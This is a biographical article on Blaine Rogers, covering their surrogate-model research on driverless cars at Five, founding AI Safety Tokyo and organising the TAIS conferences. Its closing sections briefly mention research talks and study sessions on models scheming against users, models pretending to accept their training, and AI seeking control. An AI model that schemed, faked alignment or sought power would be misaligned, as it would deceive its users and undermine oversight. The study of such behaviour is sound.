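# Blaine Rogers: from machine learning engineer to AI safety organiser in Tokyo

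## Education and engineering work before AI Safety Tokyo

Blaine William Rogers is a machine learning engineer who founded AI Safety Tokyo, an English-language interest group in Japan, in January 2023. They also helped start the Technical AI Safety (TAIS) conferences, which were held in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025 and in Oxford in 2026. They work for Noeon Research, an AI company that has co-organised all three. Before this, they worked on driverless cars at Five, a British startup, where they co-wrote a paper on more efficient ways to test a car's software in simulation.

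AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Rogers is known mainly for field-building rather than research. Field-building means bringing people into a research field through study groups, talks, conferences and introductions. AI Safety Tokyo's mission, according to its *自己紹介* ("self-introduction"), is to get people in Japanese universities and companies to think about AI safety and then to work on it.

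### Education and early career

Most of the public information about Rogers's earlier career comes from Rogers. After AI Safety Tokyo's first year, they posted a funding proposal for the group on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, and included their qualifications for running it. They list a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and four years as a machine learning engineer. At Five, they regularly hosted machine learning reading groups. They also describe doing a good deal of science communication through essays, public speaking and appearances on children's television. Rogers does not name the university, give dates or a job title, or say how many of the four years they spent at Five, and refers readers to a LinkedIn profile for the rest.

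The claims in this pitch to investors are modest, although some self-promotion is to be expected. The 2021 paper independently supports one of them by listing Five as Rogers's employer.

### Five

Stan Boland and Steve Allpress founded Five in 2016. Boland had built and sold several technology companies, including the chip developer Icera, which Nvidia bought for $367 million in 2011. According to eeNews Europe's *Bosch buys UK driverless car software startup Five*, the company raised more than $78 million and ran trials in London in 2019. It aimed for Level 4 automation, in which a car drives itself without a human ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions.

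Five then gave up on running robotaxis and, according to PYMNTS's *Bosch Acquires UK Autonomous Driving Firm Five AI*, later put itself up for sale. By then its main product was a cloud platform for other engineers to build and test self-driving software. Bosch, the German engineering group that bought Five, says the platform analyses data from test vehicles, generates difficult scenarios and simulates them in very large numbers. Five had about 140 staff at six British sites, with its headquarters in Cambridge.

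Taylor Wessing (2022), the law firm that advised Five, announced the company's sale to Bosch on 12 April 2022. Five and Bosch did not disclose the price, and the deal still needed antitrust approval. Bosch's lawyers, Ashurst (2022), announced their part in the acquisition on 1 July. Bosch planned to put Five into its Cross-Domain Computing Solutions division and merge the two companies' software tools.

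### The 2021 paper on surrogate models

Realistic simulations of driverless cars take a great deal of computing, which is a problem for anyone selling a testing platform. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues proposed a way to skip the most computationally demanding part.

In a driverless car's software, a detector turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects and their positions, which a planner uses to decide how to drive. The sensor in the paper is LiDAR, which measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off the surroundings. The detector is a large neural network, and it makes errors. Engineers need to know how those errors affect the planner's decisions, ideally over millions of different road situations, but nobody can collect and label that many on real roads.

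A simulator can supply the situations, but it takes a lot of computation to simulate each LiDAR laser pulse and run the detector on every frame. The process is also roundabout, because the simulator already has the exact position of every car. It converts those positions into millions of laser measurements, which the detector then converts back into less accurate positions.

A planner in a real car gets a list of objects from the detector, with some objects missing and others slightly out of place. Giving the planner the true positions instead is very fast, but a planner that drives well on a perfect list may crash on a real one. The detector's mistakes can be put back in with a surrogate model, a model that takes little compute and is trained to imitate the outputs, errors included, of one that takes much more.

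In symbols, let *s* be the full state of the simulated world, *h* the step that turns it into LiDAR readings, *f* the detector and *g* the planner. A full simulation computes *g(f(h(s)))*. Sadeghi and colleagues replace *s* with a short list of facts about each object, *s̃*, and replace the detector with a small network, *f̃*, such that

*g(f̃(s̃)) ≈ g(f(h(s)))*

The list contains facts that ought to affect whether a detector finds an object: its position, speed, rate of turn, size and type, and how much of it other objects hide. The simulator already has most of these. To estimate how much of an object is hidden, the method casts a few simulated rays and calculates what proportion end at that object.

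To get training data, the researchers ran the real detector over a set of simulated drives. In each frame, they paired its detections with the true objects, using a standard algorithm that finds the best overall matching. Each true object became one training example, which recorded facts about the object and the detector's result for it. This stage requires running the real detector, which takes a lot of compute, but engineers only have to do it once per detector and can then test as many planners as they like.

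The surrogate outputs probabilities, because a detector may find a half-hidden car in one frame and miss it in the next. For each object the network gives a chance of detection, plus a normal distribution (a bell curve) for where the detector would place it. Training maximises

*Σᵢ [ log p(dᵢ | s̃ᵢ) + dᵢ · log p(posᵢ | s̃ᵢ) ]*

where *dᵢ* is 1 if the detector found object *i* and 0 if it missed it, and *posᵢ* is the position it reported. The first term rewards the network for predicting hits and misses. The second rewards it for predicting the reported position, and drops out when the detector missed the object, since then there is no position to predict.

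The surrogate starts from real objects and considers them one at a time, so it can miss or misplace an object but, unlike real detectors, can never invent one. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it for future work, and it matters for one of their results below.

The paper scores both the detector and the surrogate against the ground truth, which is the simulator's own record of where everything is. The best surrogate is the one whose score is closest to the detector's, even when that score is poor. But if the detector misses half of all objects, a surrogate could get the same score by missing a different half. So the paper also compares the surrogate's output with the detector's directly, object by object, and in that comparison a higher score is better.

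### Two experiments in simulation

The paper tests the method in Carla, an open-source driving simulator, on two tasks. The first is adaptive cruise control, in which the simulated car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly swerves into the next lane and reveals a parked car ahead. The simulated car has to brake in time.

The detector here was PIXOR, a published LiDAR detector, and the planner was a very simple one that holds a constant speed and brakes for obstacles. The authors compared their neural surrogate with three simpler substitutes:

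- the true positions, with no errors at all;
- a logistic regression, which predicts which objects the detector will miss but gives exact positions for the rest;
- a "Gaussian fuzzer", which adds random noise to positions and speeds but never misses anything.

On a test drive held out of the training data, PIXOR found 47.6% of the objects within 50 metres. The neural surrogate found 53.3%, the logistic regression 23.8% and the fuzzer, by design, 100%. The neural surrogate also came closest to PIXOR's mean squared position error, with 0.267 against 0.273, and was better than the logistic regression at missing the same objects as PIXOR. About 16% of PIXOR's detections on that drive were of objects that weren't there, an error none of the substitutes can reproduce.

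The effect on the driving was large:

| | PIXOR detector | Neural surrogate | Logistic regression | Gaussian fuzzer | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking (1 = maximum) | 1 | 1 | 0.518 | 0.378 | 0.093 |
| Time of hardest braking (seconds) | 13.5 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 19.0 | 19.9 |
| Detector or substitute, seconds per frame | 1.511 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Whole simulation, seconds per frame | 1.644 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

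With true positions, the car slowed gently and always used less than a tenth of its braking power. With PIXOR it had to brake as hard as it could, and with the neural surrogate it did the same at the same moment. Testing this planner on true positions alone would have missed the problem.

The fuzzer did barely better than the true positions. It leaves out missed detections, which delay braking, and Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the result to this. The average gap between the car's path and its path in the PIXOR run was 98% as large with the fuzzer as with the true positions, compared with 32% for the logistic regression and 8% for the neural surrogate. In this scenario, at least, knowing when the detector misses something matters much more than knowing how large its position errors are.

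The surrogate ran about 90 times faster than PIXOR, and the simulation as a whole ran about 19 times faster, which the paper rounds to 100 and 20. Working out which objects hide which takes most of the remaining time. These timings come from an ordinary Intel processor. Detectors normally run on graphics processors, where they are much quicker, so a company that already has graphics processors should expect a smaller speed-up. The paper argues that not needing them for the detector is itself a considerable saving.

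The first experiment's single braking scenario is weak evidence. The second experiment covered about a hundred times as much driving, using the Carla leaderboard, a public benchmark of city and motorway driving. The detector was CenterPoint, another published LiDAR model, which the authors trained on simulated data and Five's own real-world data. It detected pedestrians as well as vehicles. The planner followed a fixed route and made emergency stops. This time the authors compared the surrogate only with the true positions.

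| | CenterPoint detector | Neural surrogate | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median time between collisions (seconds) | 41.3 | 62.8 | 471.0 |
| Average share of route completed | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |

The collision count is the strongest result in the paper. Testing on true positions would have missed more than half of the crashes with vehicles, while the surrogate's count was within three of the correct number. The surrogate was less accurate on the time between collisions, with a median about 50% longer than CenterPoint's, though the true positions were off by a factor of eleven.

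On route completion, the surrogate did slightly worse than the true positions. CenterPoint sometimes reported an obstacle where there was only street furniture, which disrupted the planner and kept the car from finishing its route. The surrogate cannot produce false obstacles, so the car using it kept going. In 2021, the method could give a decent estimate of how often a car crashes, but not of how often it gets stuck.

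Sadeghi and his co-author John Redford published a follow-up without Rogers in 2023. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) modelled several of its baselines on the two papers and presented a surrogate that does produce false detections.

### Rogers's part in the work

The paper appeared at a workshop on machine learning for autonomous driving at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences. Rogers is the second of seven authors, all of them at Five, and the paper does not list their individual contributions. It is therefore fair to credit Rogers with a substantial piece of applied research as part of a team, but not with the idea or any particular experiment.

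Rogers does not describe the paper as the start of their interest in AI safety, though it is about finding dangerous failures before a system goes into use. The paper concerns the safety of a driving system, where the danger is a detector that misses a parked car, and it does not discuss systems with unintended goals. When Rogers set out their qualifications for running AI Safety Tokyo, they left out the paper and mentioned Five only for the reading groups.

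## Starting AI Safety Tokyo and running its study group, 2023 to 2025

The reading groups at Five were good practice for running AI Safety Tokyo, whose main activity is a study group, or *benkyoukai*. Rogers held one nearly every week in the organisation's first year.

### The move to Japan

Rogers was still at Five when the 2021 paper came out, and by January 2023 they were in Japan starting AI Safety Tokyo. They do not say in their funding proposal or on the group's website when or why they moved, or how they became interested in AI safety. They had passed N2, the second-highest of five levels of the Japanese-Language Proficiency Test, but thought it mattered more that they were "physically in Japan" and could knock on people's doors and invite them to lunch.

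Rogers paid for the group themselves at first because visa problems kept them from looking for funding. After resolving those problems, they wrote a funding proposal in which they described AI Safety Tokyo's aim as building a safety community in Tokyo from zero. At their most hopeful, they wanted the group to become Asia's AI safety hub, finding talented people and sending them wherever they could do the most good.

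AI Safety Tokyo's founding date is slightly unclear. Its website gives January 2023 and Rogers says early 2023, but the group dates its social events to 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rogers may have been holding informal gatherings before the study group began.

### AI safety in Japan in 2023

Rogers writes that when they founded the group, nobody else in Japan wanted to work on AI safety, as far as they could tell from "some light research". That isn't literally true. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, Krakovna (2017) describes going to Tokyo, where she gave an overview of AI safety research and discussed long-term risks on a panel with Hiroshi Nakagawa of the University of Tokyo. Most people she met there cared more about near-term ethics but were curious about the long term. The following August, in *Welcome to Rationality and Friendly AI in Tokyo (仮)*, Massaräinen (2018) announced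 regular meetups for people interested in rationality, cognitive science and AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

Esa Koskinen, now a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, also dates the first gatherings in Japan to 2018. He says they became much more regular and structured once Rogers's group started, though as a director he is not a neutral source. The clearest counterexample to Rogers's claim is Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) lists his 2018 paper on how machine intelligence might develop.

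Still, Rogers was mostly right. As late as June 2024, Takahashi saw little attention to long-term AI risks in Japan and only a minor Japanese presence in alignment research. Rogers had missed a few people, but they do not seem to have had an established group to join.

That changed quickly in 2023, and Rogers gives other people much of the credit. On 11 and 12 March, the British AI safety company Conjecture and the Japanese AI and neuroscience company Araya held the Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. Conjecture and Araya's *Event details* (2023) explains that Japanese and Western safety research had developed mostly separately, and that the hosts wanted to bring 30 to 40 people together. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* counts 65 participants: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online.

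Participants later set up a Slack channel that grew to nearly 150 members, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. But the organisers struggled to explain the ideas. The word "alignment" translates badly into Japanese, the introductory talk was too fast and too technical, and many Japanese participants expected AI to get along with people anyway. Conjecture was unsure afterwards whether the conversation would continue. A group that meets every week might sustain it better than a two-day conference can.

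Simon McGregor, Rory Greig and Chris Buckley organised a session on alignment at the artificial life conference ALIFE 2023 in July. AI Safety Tokyo's *Interested in AI Safety?* advertises the session but states that the group had no part in it. However, Rogers says the group made a good impression on Japanese artificial life researchers.

The alignment conference also led to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that Takahashi chairs. He dates its founding to 2023 in his abstract for OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024). His slides for the same talk list September 2024, which must be a slip, since he gave the talk in June of that year. Rogers calls ALIGN a funding organisation, but Takahashi describes a broader programme of research, community building and public outreach. AI Safety Tokyo holds its sessions in English, and its website refers people who would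 rather study in Japanese to ALIGN.

In a reply to Shoka Kadoi's *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?*, Harold Godsoe, a Tokyo lawyer who calls himself a founding member of AI Safety Tokyo, suggested that the usual arguments did badly in Japan because they were too abstract. People in AI safety tend to argue that there is a small chance of one very specific disaster, so everyone must act now to prevent it. Godsoe thought Japanese audiences would more easily accept that AI is very likely to disrupt society, and that gathering information is therefore urgent. He called this a hunch and said it needed much more support.

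### How the study group works

AI Safety Tokyo discusses one topic per session, usually a new paper or a recent policy development. The sessions assume no prior knowledge and are aimed at interested laypeople with a technical bent. Members come from computer science, mathematics, physics, law and philosophy. The group compares its meetings to seminars for the introductory safety course "that your university doesn't offer yet".

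Before a session, the organisers post a short introduction with some questions and a link to the reading. A member or guest then leads the discussion. Rogers equates attending the seminars with at least two hours of discussion, so a session presumably lasts about that long.

On 17 April 2024, Rogers and Godsoe took the group through two documents from Gladstone AI, an American company. One was an action plan for the US government on catastrophic risks from AI, with a draft AI bill in a footnote. The other was a survey of AI companies and where their research was heading. AI Safety Tokyo's *The Gladstone AI Reports* gives the evening's questions as whether the plan fit with what the US government was already doing, such as its executive order on AI, and whether the survey's warnings had any force. To introduce the survey, the organisers supplied a summary written by ChatGPT, which covered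 AI's economic promise and the possibility that people would use AI for hacking or designing bioweapons.

This seems a sensible use of the attendees' expertise, since the group needed a lawyer to follow a draft bill and an engineer to follow a survey of AI research. Other sessions covered whether GPT is conscious, Japan's AI Promotion Act, and new research that guests presented themselves.

The group also considered doubts about its own cause. In late 2023 it joined ACX Tokyo, a monthly discussion group, to talk about a tournament in which forecasters with strong track records put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety and a guest lecturer at the study group that year, puts it above 90%. The unsigned introduction to AI Safety Tokyo's *ACX Tokyo* session lists reasons to side with the forecasters. One is that AI safety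 is suspiciously appealing to introverts, because it lets them save the world by doing maths in their bedrooms. Another is the community's poor standards of reasoning on this sort of question.

### Who came

All the attendance figures come from Rogers, who gave the first set in the funding proposal and the second in a 2025 update.

| | First year | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| Study group meetings | 47 | not given |
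| Average attendance | 7 | 7 |
| New people | 52 | 54 |
| New people who came more than once | 31 | 16 |

The group met 47 times in its first year, with 4 to 13 people at each meeting and an average of 7. If 21 people came only once, the other 31 came about ten times each on average, so the group had a committed core. Members worked at companies such as Google, Amazon and Rakuten and at institutions such as RIKEN and the University of Tokyo. Besides Yudkowsky, the guest lecturers were Colin Rowat of the Rakuten Institute of Technology and the independent safety researchers Nicky Pochinkov and Stephen Fowler.

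In the later period, the share of newcomers who returned fell from 60% to 30%. A likely reason is that the group switched from weekly to monthly meetings, which gave people fewer chances to come back. It still met weekly in April 2024 but had gone monthly by the time of the update. By then Rogers had moved back to the UK, and the group had 13 regulars, people who had attended two of the last three seminars.

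Rogers gives a total of 52 repeat attendees, but the other figures, 31 and 16, add up to 47. The missing five may be people who came once in the first year and returned later. Or Rogers may have copied the wrong number, since 52 is also the total attendance for year one.

The claim that matters most for field-building is that the group changed people's careers. Rogers says that in its first year it turned at least four mid-career academics and professionals into "HEAs", the Centre for Effective Altruism's term for highly engaged effective altruists. They describe the four like this:

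- one was working closely with ALIGN;
- one had helped teach a course on AI governance and was starting an organisation to share safety practices among AI companies;
- one was looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI labs;
- one was "investigating a transition" into safety research.

Only the first two had clearly started doing something new. The others were interested in changing careers but hadn't yet done so, so Rogers overstates the results a little by calling them "actual career changes" elsewhere in the proposal. An anonymous member says they would have been much less interested in moving into AI safety without Rogers, but Rogers chose which testimonials to include.

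Part of the difficulty was that there were few jobs to move into. In the 2025 update, Rogers wrote that many regulars wanted to work in safety but lacked good opportunities in Japan. Most local AI safety groups recruit students, while AI Safety Tokyo mainly reached mid-career people, who have more skills but also worry more about job security.

### Seminars for business people

In 2024 AI Safety Tokyo also worked with the AI Industry Foundation, which Rogers describes as short-lived, on 14 seminars for business people, which reached another 31 people. That April, the seminars took place on Tuesdays and the study group met on Wednesdays, and there was an international conference at the start of the month.

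The organisers reused some material. AI Safety Tokyo's *AIIF Masterclass* (2024) on AI capabilities covered the Gladstone survey the week before the study group discussed it. Other seminars had little to do with safety. In the *AIIF Masterclass* (2024) of 23 April, Rogers discussed which AI companies were in Tokyo and what their growth meant for local businesses. A July session, which AI Safety Tokyo also advertised, presented Japan's ambition to become the world's most AI-friendly country as an opportunity. Rogers acknowledges that the series had less technical safety content, so those 31 people should not be counted as newcomers to AI safety.

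### Three talks in 2023

Rogers gave three outside talks in the group's first year, all about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

The talk at TEDxOtemachi on 11 March 2023 was for the general public. The Japan AI Alignment Conference opened elsewhere in the city the same day, and OpenAI released GPT-4 three days later. AI Safety Tokyo announced the talk as being about why language models "can't (yet) be trusted", and Rogers sums it up as a case for caution. The "yet" leaves open that later models might earn people's trust.

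The group came back to the question that spring at *Conversational AI Safety*, a social event with ten-minute talks and open discussion. In its introduction to the event, AI Safety Tokyo asked how reliable people had found GPT and quoted OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. OpenAI warned in the report that the model could write convincing but subtly false text, and that its safeguards were limited and sometimes brittle. Anyone arguing for caution in early 2023 could cite this warning, though it came out too late for the TEDx talk.

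Rogers taught undergraduates at the Shibaura Institute of Technology the mathematics behind language models and touched on safety. For Meritas Asia, part of an international alliance of law firms, they explained which uses of generative AI are riskier than others and how lawyers could work around the models' unreliability. Rogers thought professionals could use language models well if they knew where the models tended to fail.

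### Selling the first year

After paying for the group for a year, Rogers tried to get some money back through an impact certificate, a share in the credit for a charitable project. Investors buy these certificates hoping that a charity or grantmaker will later buy them for more.

Scott Alexander explains this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a made-up $50,000 campaign for an animal rights law in Norway. He declines to fund it because he doubts it will work, and two investors put in $25,000 each. The law passes. An animal charity decides it would have paid $75,000 for this result and buys the certificates for that amount. Each investor gets $37,500, a 50% profit, although on Manifund they can only give that money to other charities.

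Alexander also runs a grants programme, and projects he didn't fund in the 2024 round could sell certificates on Manifund. Rogers had applied for a grant and agreed to have the project listed there.

Rogers thought AI Safety Tokyo had done as well in its first year as the university groups they knew, so they based the minimum valuation, $60,000, on the pay of university group organisers. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was reportedly paying these organisers $60,000 to $95,000 a year, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had paid $60,000 to $90,000.

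Rogers kept 99% of the certificate, the most Manifund allows, which left 1% for investors, at a cost of $600 based on a $60,000 valuation. Austin Chen of Manifund bought enough to meet the minimum, so the sale seems to have raised about $600. Chen was impressed by the group's conference plans and the dedication it takes to hold weekly study sessions, but he didn't know whether any of the large funders would want to buy the certificate from him.

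The main problem with the offer was that the project had already succeeded. Investors normally get a low early price in return for the risk that a project will fail. Here they could profit only if a funder paid more than $60,000, which was already Rogers's estimate of the full value. There were only five likely buyers, and one of them, Alexander, had ruled out buying any certificate that he valued at less than half its starting price, in this case $30,000.

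The proposal also includes Rogers's estimate of how likely the group had been to succeed. Rogers starts from a widely repeated statistic, for which they could find no source, that 30% of nonprofits fail within ten years. If the same share survives each year, the chance of surviving the first year is 0.7^(1/10), or about 96%. Because survival is a low bar, Rogers also estimates a 50% chance that anyone besides their friends would show up and keep coming. They estimate a 20% chance that the group would do as well as it did, but admit they had no basis for that number.

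The 20% is a guess, but it gives a rough idea of a more normal price. An investor in January 2023 who accepted that guess, and who valued a successful year at $60,000 and anything less at nothing, should have paid at most $12,000 for the whole certificate. Saul Munn, who put in $50, told Rogers he would have been much keener at a valuation of $20,000 or even $5,000. Another commenter, Alyssa Riceman, thought the work was valuable but didn't invest because the price was too high.

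An investor called Jason asked how much of the first year's success was Rogers's doing. If each contributor sold a certificate for the same results, funders could pay for them several times. Rogers replied that all impact markets have this problem and that the final buyer had to resolve it. They then claimed credit for everything in the proposal that they hadn't attributed to someone else. Luis Costigan, a member of the group, backed them up, while noting that Rogers was a friend.

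Rogers's pricing didn't help, but other sellers struggled too. In a 2024 review of its programmes, Manifund reports that only 12 projects from Alexander's round raised their minimum, about $50,000 in total. Many investors found the system confusing. Alexander had already given grants to the most obviously good projects, and the funders' criteria for buying certificates later were vague. Interest was so low that Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. In a separate trial, the best projects received no money from investors up front, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would probably have worked just as well.

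Rogers agreed that their certificate was a poor fit for the market. They told investors they had ticked the box on the grant application "because why not".

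## Noeon Research, the TAIS conferences and the return to Britain, 2024 to 2026

The conference plans that had impressed Chen were for TAIS 2024, which Rogers's employer, Noeon Research, sponsored.

### Noeon Research

Noeon Research is a startup of about 30 people headquartered in Tokyo. It describes its goal on the job board TokyoDev as "interpretable general intelligence". Its system is neuro-symbolic, combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

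Noeon's software takes a problem described in ordinary language, such as drawing up a staff rota, and turns it into a graph of the things involved and the relations between them, giving each item a type. It then translates the graph into formal constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for an answer satisfying all of them. Noeon says that people can inspect, audit and reverse every step. This matters most at the first step, because if the graph misrepresents the problem, the solver's answer will satisfy the wrong constraints.

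The company presents this design as its contribution to safety, saying it focuses on interpretability "in order to unlock capabilities safely". All of this comes from a recruitment profile with no test results. Noeon is also trying to build general AI, so it has a commercial interest in being known for taking safety seriously.

AI Safety Tokyo's members' page lists Rogers as Noeon's Research Communications Officer, a title that suggests explaining research rather than doing engineering. The page is undated, but it still describes the study group as weekly, so it was probably written while Rogers lived in Japan. It also lists Noeon's chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, and Kaitlan Melone, who worked there on operations and recruitment. Rogers was still with Noeon in May 2026, when a conference programme gave their affiliation but no title.

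### TAIS 2024

Rogers announced the first conference on 6 November 2023 in *Announcing TAIS 2024* (2023), posted under the name Blaine. The conference would be free, with room for 150 people. Rogers's main argument for holding it in Tokyo was that people outside Japan often overlook Japanese specialists in fields such as artificial life, collective behaviour and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn.

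Rogers wrote up the results in July 2024 in *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* (2024). The write-up gives four aims:

- to show Japanese researchers new to the field what technical safety research looks like in practice;
- to let established researchers share ideas;
- to build a good international reputation for AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon;
- to become a "Schelling conference", one that people in the field attend because they expect everyone else to be there.

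Rogers says that the conference "certainly" achieved the first three and that it was too early to judge the fourth. The second matches the announcement's main goal, which was for specialists to share their research and learn from each other. But none of the four refers to access to Japanese research, which the announcement had given as a benefit of meeting in Tokyo.

The conference took place on 5 and 6 April 2024 at the Plaza Heisei in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay. AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon organised it with help from Reaktor Japan, ALIGN and the AI Industry Foundation. There were 105 people in the room, including the speakers. About 400 people watched some of the live stream, with at most 18 watching at once.

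The 18 talks covered six research agendas:

- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a particular neural network does what it does by studying its internal parts;
- developmental interpretability, which studies how those parts form during training;
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise very capable AI systems, for example by using weaker AIs to check stronger ones with a human in charge;
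- agent foundations, which aims at designs that researchers can prove safe;
- causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what a system has a reason to do;
- artificial life, which includes recreating natural systems in software in order to understand them.

Developmental interpretability and artificial life both connect to the Japanese specialisms in the announcement. Developmental interpretability draws on the work of Sumio Watanabe, who created singular learning theory. The speakers on it were Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden of the research organisation Timaeus. Manuel Baltieri came from Araya, the Tokyo company that had co-hosted the 2023 alignment conference. Other speakers included Hoagy Cunningham of Anthropic, Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

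Researchers also sent in 25 submissions. The organisers considered 19 relevant, and offered talks to five and poster slots to the other 14. Only seven people presented posters, two of them without being there. Fazl Barez and Alex Spies shared the poster prize, Barez for a poster on language models relearning concepts that researchers had removed, and Spies for one on how models represent mazes.

The best evidence on the third aim, reputation, comes from before the event. In a comment on AI Safety Tokyo's funding proposal, Chen took Hendrycks and Ryan Kidd's plans to attend as a strong sign, since both gave out AI safety grants through Manifund, and noted that Scott Alexander had mentioned the conference on his blog. So the conference had attracted some attention among people who fund the field. Rogers instead relies on a survey of attendees, who are poorly placed to judge an organisation's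 reputation elsewhere.

### The 2024 survey

The organisers got 68 replies from people who had attended in person. Rogers gives the response rate as 58%, but 68 out of 105 is 65%. A rate of 58% would mean about 117 people, so the organisers may have divided by the number of surveys they sent. The respondents were self-selected, and Rogers warns that they may not represent everyone who came.

The organisers particularly wanted to know whether experts had found the conference useful. Conjecture had admitted that the 2023 conference did little for people who already knew the subject. Much of that event introduced alignment to newcomers, and there were no small-group sessions for more advanced participants. Conjecture thought the event had probably not advanced any expert's research ideas, and some experts felt they could have spent the time better.

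At TAIS, 15 of the 19 speakers answered the survey. Thirteen of them said that the conference had been worth the preparation and whatever else they could have done with the time. Rogers points out that speakers who thought the conference was a waste of time may have skipped the survey for the same reason. Rogers says that even if all four who didn't reply are counted as dissatisfied, "at least 70%" of the speakers found it worthwhile, but the correct figure is 68% (13 out of 19).

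That is still a good result, and it partly answers the 2023 criticism. But speakers present their own work, so they have more to gain than experts who come to listen. Rogers had expected the more prestigious speakers to benefit less, but found no such trend.

The results on collaboration were weaker. Rogers reports that 45% of in-person attendees met a new research collaborator, fewer than the organisers had hoped. If that percentage refers to the 68 people who replied, about 31 people met one, which would be just under 30% of all in-person attendees if none of the others did. Researchers with a high h-index, a measure of how much they publish and how often others cite it, were much less likely to report a new collaborator, perhaps because they already had enough. Rogers says it was too early to tell whether any of these meetings would lead to important research.

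Of the 68 people who replied, 26 described themselves as new to AI safety. They found the talks no harder than the experts did and were just as likely to meet a collaborator. They were the most likely to be highly satisfied, but also the only group with any neutral ratings. The categories overlap, though, and three of the 26 already worked for AI safety organisations.

Respondents were asked what they wanted more of the next year, and 60% chose structured networking, 40% unstructured networking and 30% lectures. Participants in the 2023 conference had also rated networking as its most valuable part.

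### Language and Japanese attendance

The talks were in English because simultaneous translation cost too much. Rogers had worried that this would leave Japanese attendees behind, but 80% of attendees spoke technical English. People with weaker English found the talks harder to follow but were about as satisfied as everyone else. Rogers suggests they got enough out of the networking, since about 45% of attendees spoke at least conversational Japanese.

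Only 20% were native Japanese speakers, even though most attendees lived in Japan. The organisers had translated their website, press releases and official communications into Japanese and contacted many Japanese universities and media outlets. Rogers offers two possible explanations:

- Japanese speakers who wouldn't have enjoyed a conference in English may have stayed away.
- AI safety may be so much more popular in the West that Japan's migrants, about 2% of its population, supply more interested people than the other 98%.

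Both could be true. If the first is, the survey is weak evidence about whether the language was a barrier, because the people most affected weren't there to fill it in.

The low figure also makes it harder to accept that the conference "certainly" achieved its first aim. If the 20% comes from the survey, it represents about 14 people, some of whom may already have known the field. The conference did show newcomers how safety research works, but there is little evidence that many of those newcomers were Japanese researchers. Rogers promised to work hard to make the next conference attractive to them.

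### The move and TAIS 2025

On 11 October 2024, the organisers opened submissions for the next conference. *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) added AI governance and artificial consciousness to the technical topics and asked for work that would advance AI safety in Japan. It also invited position papers explaining subjects that Japanese researchers knew little about. The editors encouraged people to submit even if their work seemed irrelevant, because they liked reading "oblique and hard-to-categorize research".

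Rogers moved back to the UK in late 2024. AI Safety Tokyo's 2025 funding update, which Rogers signed, lists among the group's achievements that it "survived a soft change in leadership when our founder moved back". The change does seem to have been soft, as Rogers was still writing the group's funding updates the following year and remained involved in the conference.

The organisers had planned TAIS 2025 for 19 April but held it a week earlier, on Saturday 12 April, at Tokyo Midtown Tower. The event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025), lists Melone and Rogers as hosts, though Rogers may not have flown back for it. This time the conference was a single afternoon with two long workshops. Ryota Kanai, of Araya and ALIGN, led one on a theory of consciousness and its implications for AI. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, led the other on the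 risks of advanced AI and how to secure it.

This left more time for conversation, as the 2024 attendees had requested. There was a 45-minute networking lunch between the workshops, and a three-hour social event for 80 people followed in the evening. The event page lists 169 attendees, but the room had only 120 seats, so that probably includes people who signed up but didn't come.

### TAIS 2026

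The third conference took place on 14 May 2026 at the Examination Schools in Oxford. Noeon ran it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, sponsored it. The event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026), does not list AI Safety Tokyo among the partners. It shows that Noeon had a British company by then, Noeon Research UK Ltd, which handled attendees' personal data.

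The venue could hold 300 people, twice the 2024 limit. Despite the conference's name, several sessions were about policy, including a panel on AI governance in the US, China and the EU and a talk on cooperation between China and the West. Barez, who had shared the poster prize two years before, gave the opening talk. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who had spoken about AI safety in Tokyo in 2017, discussed how to test whether models are inclined to scheme against their users.

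The programme lists Rogers as moderator of a 45-minute panel called "AI Safety in the age of AI reasoning". The panellists were Krakovna, Barez, Krutikov and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models. Rogers was due to question the head of their own company, Krutikov. Marcus's talk just before the panel was titled "LLMs are not the way to alignment", a view that suits a company selling an alternative. But Krakovna and Barez both work on the safety of existing models, so the panel wasn't limited to people who shared Noeon's approach.

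### AI Safety Tokyo after Rogers

The AI Safety Tokyo study group continued to meet monthly. At one meeting, Godsoe led a discussion of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. At another, Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN presented his research with Takahashi on whether an idealised general intelligence would naturally seek more control over its future. Other sessions covered models that pretend to accept their training and the possibility that people will gradually hand control of society to machines.

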